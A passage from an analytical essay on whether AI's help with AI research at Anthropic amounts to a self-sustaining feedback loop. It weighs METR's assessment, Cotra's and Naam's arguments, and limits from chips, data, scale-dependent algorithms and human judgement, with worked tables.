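METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence about other companies is much thinner. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times by the time of writing. This is one writer's estimate, and it concerns only engineering, so the effect on overall progress would be smaller.

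OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, but this is a goal rather than a measured result. Its GPT-6 Astra was only slightly above Epoch's trend in September, which is little evidence about any models it had not released. METR has worked with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on pilot risk assessments, so a similar study of either would be feasible if the company agreed. The results would help explain why Anthropic sped up. If OpenAI and Google used AI just as heavily and had not sped up, Anthropic's acceleration would look more like a recovery from a slow start or the result of something particular to Anthropic.

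### Compute kept growing

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not find that Anthropic's training compute had stayed constant. If training compute grew fourfold a year both before and during the acceleration, that growth would not explain the acceleration, but it would still account for a large part of each year's progress.

The assessment therefore doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier example of a laboratory that triples its research effort every year, a loop too weak to sustain itself still nearly doubled the pace of progress within a few years. METR's estimate of about twice the old rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, fits that laboratory as well as one whose progress will keep accelerating.

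METR saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further, because it found neither strongly diminishing returns nor visible bottlenecks, though it warned that it might have missed important ones. Forecasts that extend Anthropic's trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, such as Todd's, must also assume that the feedback loop is strong enough to keep going.

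## Estimating whether the feedback is strong enough

METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could have caused that while the company kept adding chips. To find out whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, researchers have to estimate the quantities in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Depending on the figures they use, the loop's strength ranges from about a tenth of the threshold to slightly above it. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve by a given amount, which nobody has measured well.

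### Returns to research

The best-known case that the loop could be strong enough comes from Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson estimate the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, in three steps:

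1. They measure how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science.
2. They measure how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in.
3. They compare the two growth rates.

For example, if efficiency triples in a year (1.58 doublings) while the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold (1.32 doublings), the returns are 1.58 ÷ 1.32, or 1.2. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the returns above 1. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That value is only slightly above 1, and the range extends well below it.

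The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort because laboratories have also been adding chips. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the staff doubles. If we count only staff, the returns are 1.6. If computing power also grows 3.3-fold each year and matters as much as staff, research effort has grown faster than the staff has, and the returns fall to about 1.2.

While people do the research, a value above 1 does not make progress accelerate, because better software doesn't add researchers. If the returns are 1.2 and a laboratory triples its research effort every year, efficiency grows about 3.7-fold a year, a fast but steady rate. Once AI does all the research, however, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. With returns of 1.2, that doubled effort eventually raises efficiency 2.3-fold, so each round of improvement is larger than the last.

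Forethought expects the pace of research to jump before any of this compounding. Soon after AI can do all AI research, a company could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. This jump would happen even if the returns were below 1, though progress would then slow down again. If the returns were above 1, the first such systems might produce far more advanced ones within months, using the same chips.

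Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. On the ECI's recent trend of 14 points a year, three years of progress is 42 points and ten years is 140. Even people who take the feedback loop seriously may therefore expect a large but limited burst of progress.

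According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further unit of AI progress has required more resources, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. For example, with a labour elasticity of 0.7 and self-feedback of 0.5, a fixed staff's percentage progress keeps slowing, yet the returns to research are 1.4.

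### The 15% threshold

Anthropic's staff still direct its research, so returns above 1 are not enough today. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition to cover this case:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the returns to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency to 6.5, which they take from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute. At that value, a gain of one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

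If returns to research effort are 1, a lasting 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. If a one-point improvement in a model adds the equivalent of that much effort, it is enough to produce the next improvement. Otherwise, the loop weakens with each round unless someone adds people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

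Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By the time of the Mythos Preview system card, staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is compound growth of about 9% a point.

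If each point of model improvement raises research effort by 9%, the loop's strength is about 0.56, a little over half the strength required. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would make models about 4.5 points better, which would raise research effort 1.5-fold. With full automation, the same doubling in efficiency would double research effort.

Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that staff are only one part of research effort. If staff and chips for experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in what staff can do only doubles research effort, and the loop's strength falls to 0.28.

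The calculation also leaves out a second way better software helps research. Some improvements reduce the computing power AI needs, so a laboratory can run more AI assistants on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the total over the threshold even when the main loop alone does not reach it. They think the effect is weak now, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

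### The latest gains matter more than the average

The 9% is an average over more than a year of models, but whether progress accelerates now depends on how much the next point of capability will raise productivity. If staff productivity rose from 1 to 1.3 times its original level over the first ten points, and then from 1.3 to 4 times over the last six, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last six points would add about 20% each, which is above the threshold.

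Cunningham and colleagues say the gains from better models are probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Neither of those early models was useful for much research. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding help has risen a hundredfold, which also suggests that the gains are rising.

The latest gain can be roughly calculated from published figures, though neither Anthropic nor METR has endorsed the calculation. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff claimed to be about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold rate, research effort doubles over 4.5 points, so the newest gain passes the test only if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart.

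Anthropic has not published the gap between the models, but its rate of progress allows a rough estimate. Gaining 4.5 points would take four months at its old rate of about 13.6 points a year on its own index, or about two months at 1.9 times that rate. If the models are three months apart and Anthropic was progressing at the faster rate, the gap is about 6.5 points and each point added 11%. The same doubling could therefore be above or below the threshold, and faster progress makes it less likely to pass because the gain is spread over more points. Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch's, so their points may not be equivalent.

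Even if the gap between the models were published, the productivity figures would be too rough to show whether the feedback is strong enough. If two models are five points apart, a productivity gain of 9% per point makes staff 1.5 times as productive with the newer model as with the older one, and a gain of 15% per point makes them twice as productive. Someone answering a quick Slack poll can't reliably distinguish 1.5 times from twice. If staff were really only 8 times as productive with the newest model, compared with 6 times with Mythos 5, the two models would have to be less than 1.9 points apart for the feedback to be strong enough.

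The twelvefold figure also looks less dramatic as an average. Spread over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, it would just reach the threshold. But the newest internal model is presumably well above Opus 4.8, so the average over the full distance would probably fall short.

Other evidence gives lower numbers. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated how much AI multiplied the value of their work. Their median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. If the best models gained about 14 ECI points each year, each point raised this multiplier by 3% in the first year and would raise it by less than 2% in the second. Most of the respondents don't work at Anthropic and didn't have access to its best models.

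Kwa bases his estimate on merged code rather than on people's impressions of their own speed. His minimum is a doubling over 16 points, or about 4% per point.

The table puts these figures on one scale. It counts every gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, which probably overstates the feedback. It also assumes the returns to research equal 1.

| Evidence | Change in productivity with AI | ECI points gained | Strength of the loop (threshold: 1) |
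|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 times | About 14 | 0.2 |
| Kwa's minimum | 1 to 2 times | 16 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's staff, up to Mythos Preview | 1 to 4 times | 16 | 0.6 |
| Staff with the newest internal model, if it is 8 points above Mythos 5 | 6 to 12 times | 8 | 0.6 |
| The same, if it is 4 points above | 6 to 12 times | 4 | 1.1 |

The fourfold gain in the third row comes from staff who used Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the 16 points up to Opus 4.8. If the two models have different scores, that row is slightly wrong too.

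### An estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues describe a method that doesn't use surveys. A laboratory can get more AI research done by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. They cite 2023 work implying that one extra ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI gives the gain in research effort per ECI point.

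If running AI takes up 10% of the research budget, one more ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. At the higher figure, the laboratory would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the lower figure, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short.

The method's advantage is that companies know what they spend, but they haven't published this data. The method also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. The 2023 work covers models far weaker than today's, and the figure combines studies that used different tasks. A better model may also do work that no number of copies of a weaker model could do, in which case one point is worth more than 30%.

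### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), arguing that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the same range the spending method gives if running AI takes 10% of the budget. METR's survey gives 0.2 for the year to March 2026, and its respondents' forecast for the following year implies about 0.1.

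Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next. Noahpinion sums up his case in four claims:

- AI can do only short pieces of the research process by itself.
- Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
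- Faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money.
- Progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

The fourth claim was reasonable in September 2026, when the public ECI trend was still straight, but METR's report has weakened it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but replies that much of the acceleration was catching up with the leaders. He also cites Garicano and Imas, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the other inputs.

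Naam's best evidence for the first claim is internal data that two other companies, OpenAI and Google, have published on how often their AI completes real tasks of different lengths. He calculates that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's tasks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

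If real task lengths grew as fast as METR's, AI would close the 33-fold gap in less than two years. Naam reports that METR's 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five ECI points, so closing the gap would take about five doublings, or 25 points, at a rate of 14 points a year. But he also finds that OpenAI's real task lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap has been widening.

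AI that can't be trusted with an afternoon's work can still make a researcher much faster if she directs it through short tasks. Suppose she gives it a series of tasks that would each take her 16 minutes by hand, and spends two minutes on each giving instructions and checking the result. If a fifth of the attempts fail and she redoes those tasks by hand, each task takes her 5.2 minutes on average, so she works three times as fast. If she can have the AI try again instead, with the same chance of success, she works more than six times as fast, which is still well short of twelvefold.

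Naam's second claim also applies to large numbers of AI agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less ability to solve harder ones, and that the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, Forethought's vast number of AI researchers would be worth far less than the same number of people working on varied ideas. He concedes that there is little experimental evidence and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

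### Cotra's case for superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She worked backwards from METR's doubling to how much AI must be speeding up the researchers:

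1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Algorithms depend on researchers and on chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in researchers' output has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.
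3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To stay at the new pace, researchers need more and more help from AI, so by now the gain may have to be about 10 times.

A tenfold gain in this sense is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many researchers.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain staff reported. The match is weak evidence, because METR's range allows very different answers. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and Cotra's squaring rule holds. Researchers then need about a 3-fold gain if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and about a 33-fold gain if it is 3 times as fast. Those figures don't include the extra help she adds for harder ideas.

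The step from a doubling to superintelligence is an extrapolation. Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. She argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" this outcome. It adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Cotra agreed with critics that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

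The table shows how much depends on the word "compounds". It assumes that Anthropic's index is now rising by 26 points a year, about 1.9 times its old rate, and continues that progress in three ways. This simple calculation is an illustration, not Cotra's own model.

| Time from now | The pace stays the same | The pace doubles with every 26 points gained | The pace doubles with every 18 points gained |
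|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 points | 16 points | 18 points |
| 9 months | 20 points | 28 points | 36 points |
| 12 months | 26 points | 44 points | No limit |

Over the past year, Anthropic gained about 26 points and its pace about doubled. The middle column roughly assumes that every further 26 points doubles the pace again, so growth becomes infinite after 17 months instead of 12. If the pace at the end of the year was well above the year's average, that date is sooner. After six months, the first two columns differ by only three points, little more than half of Mythos Preview's distance above Anthropic's earlier trend, so one unusually good or bad model could hide the difference.

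As Ord argues, no real laboratory would reach the infinity in the last column, because each round of improvement takes time. Anthropic's recent rounds have taken a month or two. Reaching extreme superintelligence within a year would therefore require either much shorter rounds or a very large gain from each one.

### Where Naam and Cotra part

Naam and Cotra both accept that AI helps with AI research and that ideas get harder to find. But Naam expects the next gain in capability to help research less than the last one did, while Cotra expects AI's help to grow quickly enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

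Reports from inside Anthropic support Cotra's view so far. Staff claimed gains of about 4, then 6, then 12 times with successive models, and METR thought AI's contribution had grown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, gives a reason to expect sudden jumps. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026, in his account, one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields a tireless system can make many discoveries that people have missed. The comparison fits programming and tuning an existing method better than choosing a research direction, where a program often can't check the answer.

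More of the public evidence favours Naam. METR's survey respondents expected their gains to grow more slowly in the following year. Agents working alone on NanoGPT quickly ran out of good ideas, and OpenAI's real tasks got longer more slowly than forecast. But much of this evidence concerns AI working alone or people outside Anthropic, while METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI helping people.

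If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right, Naam's second claim therefore looks doubtful for the company's last few models. Cotra's extrapolation assumes much more, namely that the gains will keep growing for another year, through models that nobody has built yet, and that no other part of the research will limit them.

### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now, but that it has been getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon. The table starts from their central figures, which give a strength of 0.56, and changes one number at a time.

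| Number | Central figure | Range of estimates | Value at which the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | 9% | 1.5% to somewhat above 15% | 15% |
| Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | About 3.7 to 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Staff's share of research effort | Counted as the whole | One-third to two-thirds | None, because a smaller share only weakens the loop |

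Either of the first two numbers alone can change the conclusion. The range for the third covers the values that would match the ECI's rise of 14 points a year, given 4.5-fold growth in training compute and different estimates of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect those estimates, which run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all methods together.

The estimates also constrain one another, so picking the most favourable value of each is misleading. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the returns to research are 2.1, and the loop appears to pass the threshold with a strength of 1.2. But with a capability response of 6.5, the ECI should then have risen by about 25 points a year, and it actually rose by 14. Lowering the capability response to fit the actual rise reduces the loop's strength to about 0.7.

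Returns of 1.4 and a staff productivity gain of 11% per point are both modest changes, but together they can still bring the loop just to the threshold. If staff account for only half of research effort, the same figures give 0.5, and the productivity gain would have to double to 22% per point to reach the threshold.

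## What could stop the feedback from continuing

The estimates of the loop's strength describe AI research in 2026. A loop that passed the threshold could still weaken later, because when AI makes one input to research plentiful, another becomes scarce. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. However, researchers may not notice a limit until they reach it.

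### Chips for experiments

AI can do some of a researcher's thinking, but it doesn't supply the chips needed to test the ideas. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that thinking twice as fast would not have let the Los Alamos physicists build the atomic bomb in half the time.

A shortage of chips matters more if chips and research labour are complements than if they are substitutes. Labour and machinery are substitutes on a farm, because a few labourers with a large machine can bring in the same harvest as many labourers without one. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a second driver is little use without a second car. In AI research, chips and labour are substitutes if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, and complements if every promising idea needs a test that uses many chips.

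Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the usual formula, with equal weights on the two inputs,

research effort = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of chips and labour. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when AI multiplies labour and the number of chips stays the same.

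| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in the third row, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That limit is still far above the usual pace, since ten years of software progress would take four months.

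*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the percentage rise in chips per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to chip prices. When relative wages rise, a laboratory that can easily replace people with chips will buy more chips per researcher. The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

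Two versions of the estimate give opposite results. The version that counts computing power gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips and labour are strong substitutes. The version that counts how many experiments near the size of the best models a laboratory can run gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

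The answers differ because computing power got much cheaper while frontier models got much larger. If the price of computation halves while the best model comes to need ten times as much of it, computation becomes cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, but a full-size experiment costs five times as much. By either measure, wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. If laboratories shifted their spending to chips because chips were cheap, they were replacing labour, but if they did so even though experiments were getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without the experiments.

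Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. You's estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs suggests a very different ratio. The first result is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

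In a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, whether progress accelerates can depend on how easily labour substitutes for chips. Suppose self-feedback is 0.4 and the labour elasticity is 0.7. If labour and chips are substitutes, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is exactly 1 and chips have two-thirds of the weight, only a third of the labour elasticity counts, and the total is 0.63. If labour and chips are complements, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and the total falls to 0.4.

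Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the weight on chips should be about two-thirds, because chips make up roughly that share of research spending. Their figures for OpenAI imply returns to research of about 0.96, which this weight reduces to 0.32. The same adjustment lowers all their other estimates to below 1, including several that were above 1 before it.

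Better algorithms could ease the shortage by letting experiments run on fewer chips. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can train twice as many test models of a given capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if researchers have to test each idea at full size, since each test then takes as many chips as a full-size training run. Small trials might save more. If a trial a thousandth of the size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But that raises the pace only once, and to sustain an acceleration AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small trials.

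The ceilings in the table also assume that laboratories currently have a balanced mix of chips and labour. If the same formula, with a σ of 0.83, were fitted to a laboratory with all of OpenAI's chips and a single slow employee, it would predict that no number of extra researchers could raise output more than 32 times, which is hard to believe.

If AI labour cannot easily substitute for chips in research, experiments will take a growing share of research budgets as that labour becomes plentiful, and untested ideas will pile up. If that share falls while research keeps speeding up, chips are probably not limiting it yet.

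### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might also lack the large training runs that make new algorithms worthwhile. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

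Researchers took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to get the same result. Most of the improvements less than doubled its efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so together they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, a network design from 2017 that most language models now use, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance. At a higher level, which takes more computation, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. In total, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at the frontier, but perhaps only a 20-fold gain for very small models. On a logarithmic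 scale, 88% of the frontier gain came from the switch to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million weights. They also didn't test data or reinforcement learning. But if they are right, algorithms improve AI much less when training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

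capability = training compute × (algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)

Suppose capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, and compute limits how much quality can help. With compute of 100 and quality of 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling quality to 100 doubles capability, but doubling it again adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute.

Algorithms that help only very large models are also hard to discover without many chips. They show little benefit in tests on small models, and some may even make those models worse.

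How fast past progress appears depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts", a method that uses only part of a network for each input and roughly doubles efficiency at any size. If a company adds it to larger and larger Transformers, their efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but compared with ordinary Transformers it doubles once and then stays the same.

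Slower growth in compute could delay AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that, under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. But the forecast assumes there will be no self-sustaining software acceleration, so it is not evidence against one.

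Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed number of chips. If growth in compute stopped, people or AI might develop algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the historical data, because compute was growing throughout the period they cover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns against replacing the question that matters, what would happen with constant compute, with an easier one.

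The feedback could be limited if algorithmic progress depends on scale. Laboratories could check for this by recording how much the best model trained on a small, fixed budget improves each year. If small models stop improving while large ones continue to improve, progress depends on scale.

### Parts of the work that AI can't improve

AI will probably help with some parts of making a model much more than others. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, its cost falls to $5 million and the total falls from $100 million to $55 million, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step became free, training would only be twice as efficient.

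The feedback weakens if AI improves only one of the two processes. At first, a 1% gain in the process AI is improving makes the whole about 0.5% more efficient. After the tenfold gain, another 1% gain adds only 0.09%, because that process now accounts for an eleventh of the cost. Progress then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process.

Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum speed, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Savings like this are worth a lot of money to a frontier laboratory, but they can't continue for long within a single program.

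AI progress as a whole may have a much higher limit. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden suppose that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient after AI takes over AI research. They treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The range reflects their assumptions, because nobody has measured the limits.

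AI may also be able to do some research tasks but not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements that give a laboratory more AI labour from those that let AI take on new tasks. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 20% of the work, unlimited AI labour makes research at most five times as fast. More copies of the same AI can't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that cuts the human share to 10% raises it to ten times.

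### Data

Some of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but he allows some exceptions, including new network architectures from DeepSeek and Google, a newer rule for adjusting a model's weights, and the methods that made reinforcement learning work. He thinks data helped with reinforcement learning too, by making models good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, which gave training something to reward.

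In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in the design and training of models with improvements in data. The model designs ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the data ranged from a small 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger, more carefully filtered one from 2025. Better data mattered more, but they warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed by no more than threefold in efficiency. Epoch AI suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data and a handful of algorithms that work best at large scale may account for most of the measured gains.

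If data is the main source of progress, AI that is good at inventing algorithms won't be enough to keep the feedback going. Cunningham and colleagues think laboratories can get the large gain from filtering the web only once. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning tasks, which AI could help design.

In mathematics and programming, AI can already generate useful training data, because one model can write problems for another to solve and a program can check the answers. This is much harder when the answer can only be found by observing the outside world, such as whether a medical treatment worked or a manager hired the right person. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It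 concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

If companies started paying sharply more for human-made examples but their models improved little, that would suggest that data has become the limit. Companies publish almost nothing about this spending.

### Human judgement

Even with enough data and chips, someone has to decide what to investigate. It is hard to train AI to make this decision because the results of a bad choice may take months to appear, and nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced.

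The evidence about AI's judgement is mixed. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't prove that an idea will work. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. Mythos Preview beat people more often than not in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, but single decisions are easier to judge than a year-long research programme.

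AI can do research by itself and still leave people with plenty to do. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a laboratory that first pays for agents to find the easy improvements cheaply, then pays people to find the rest. As the agents get better, people move on to harder problems, and their judgement may become more valuable.

Running more experiments could partly replace judgement, because a laboratory that can try ten directions doesn't have to pick the right one. But more experiments need more chips, so a shortage of chips makes good judgement more important. If human judgement becomes the main limit, AI will keep making individual tasks faster while whole projects take about as long as before to produce a useful result.

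### Fast progress on tasks that a program can check

Several of these limits are weakest in mathematics and coding, where AI can make its own data and a program can judge the results. AI could therefore improve very quickly at such tasks while its broader abilities lag. Researchers can often check whether a change improves a training program, so the research loop could continue without much progress in fields such as management or medicine.

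Cunningham and colleagues model two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, while broad capability is useful in the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. Suppose its total elasticity is 1.2, so that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 0.2%. If the same 1% gain makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further gains, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%. AI algorithms would then improve at an increasing pace while broader progress slowed.

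Most of AI's most striking recent achievements are in tasks where the results can be checked. To illustrate the pace of progress, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is only weak evidence that AI's broad abilities lag, because companies can also be slow to adopt AI that would help them.

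Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes current AI as getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few, and expects it to become about 95% reliable at many things that now rarely work. If so, the gap in AI's performance between tasks with checkable results and other tasks may stay modest, but there is also less reason to expect a sudden leap in AI research.

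Gains could also spread from narrow abilities to broad ones. An AI working to improve its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either would help with messy jobs that produce little data. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, but faster progress on narrow abilities would lead to more attempts at one.

### A temporary spurt or a lasting acceleration

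Limits that affect only part of the work can produce a burst of acceleration that later fades. Suppose AI can improve processes that make up 90% of the cost of training a model, while the other 10% never gets more efficient. The first doubling of efficiency in the 90% takes a year, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

| Doubling in the part AI improves | How long it takes | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth, as a yearly rate | Share of cost in the part that never improves |
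|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1.8 | 1.8-fold | 18% |
| Second | 9 months | 3.1 | 2.0-fold | 31% |
| Third | 6.8 months | 4.7 | 2.13-fold | 47% |
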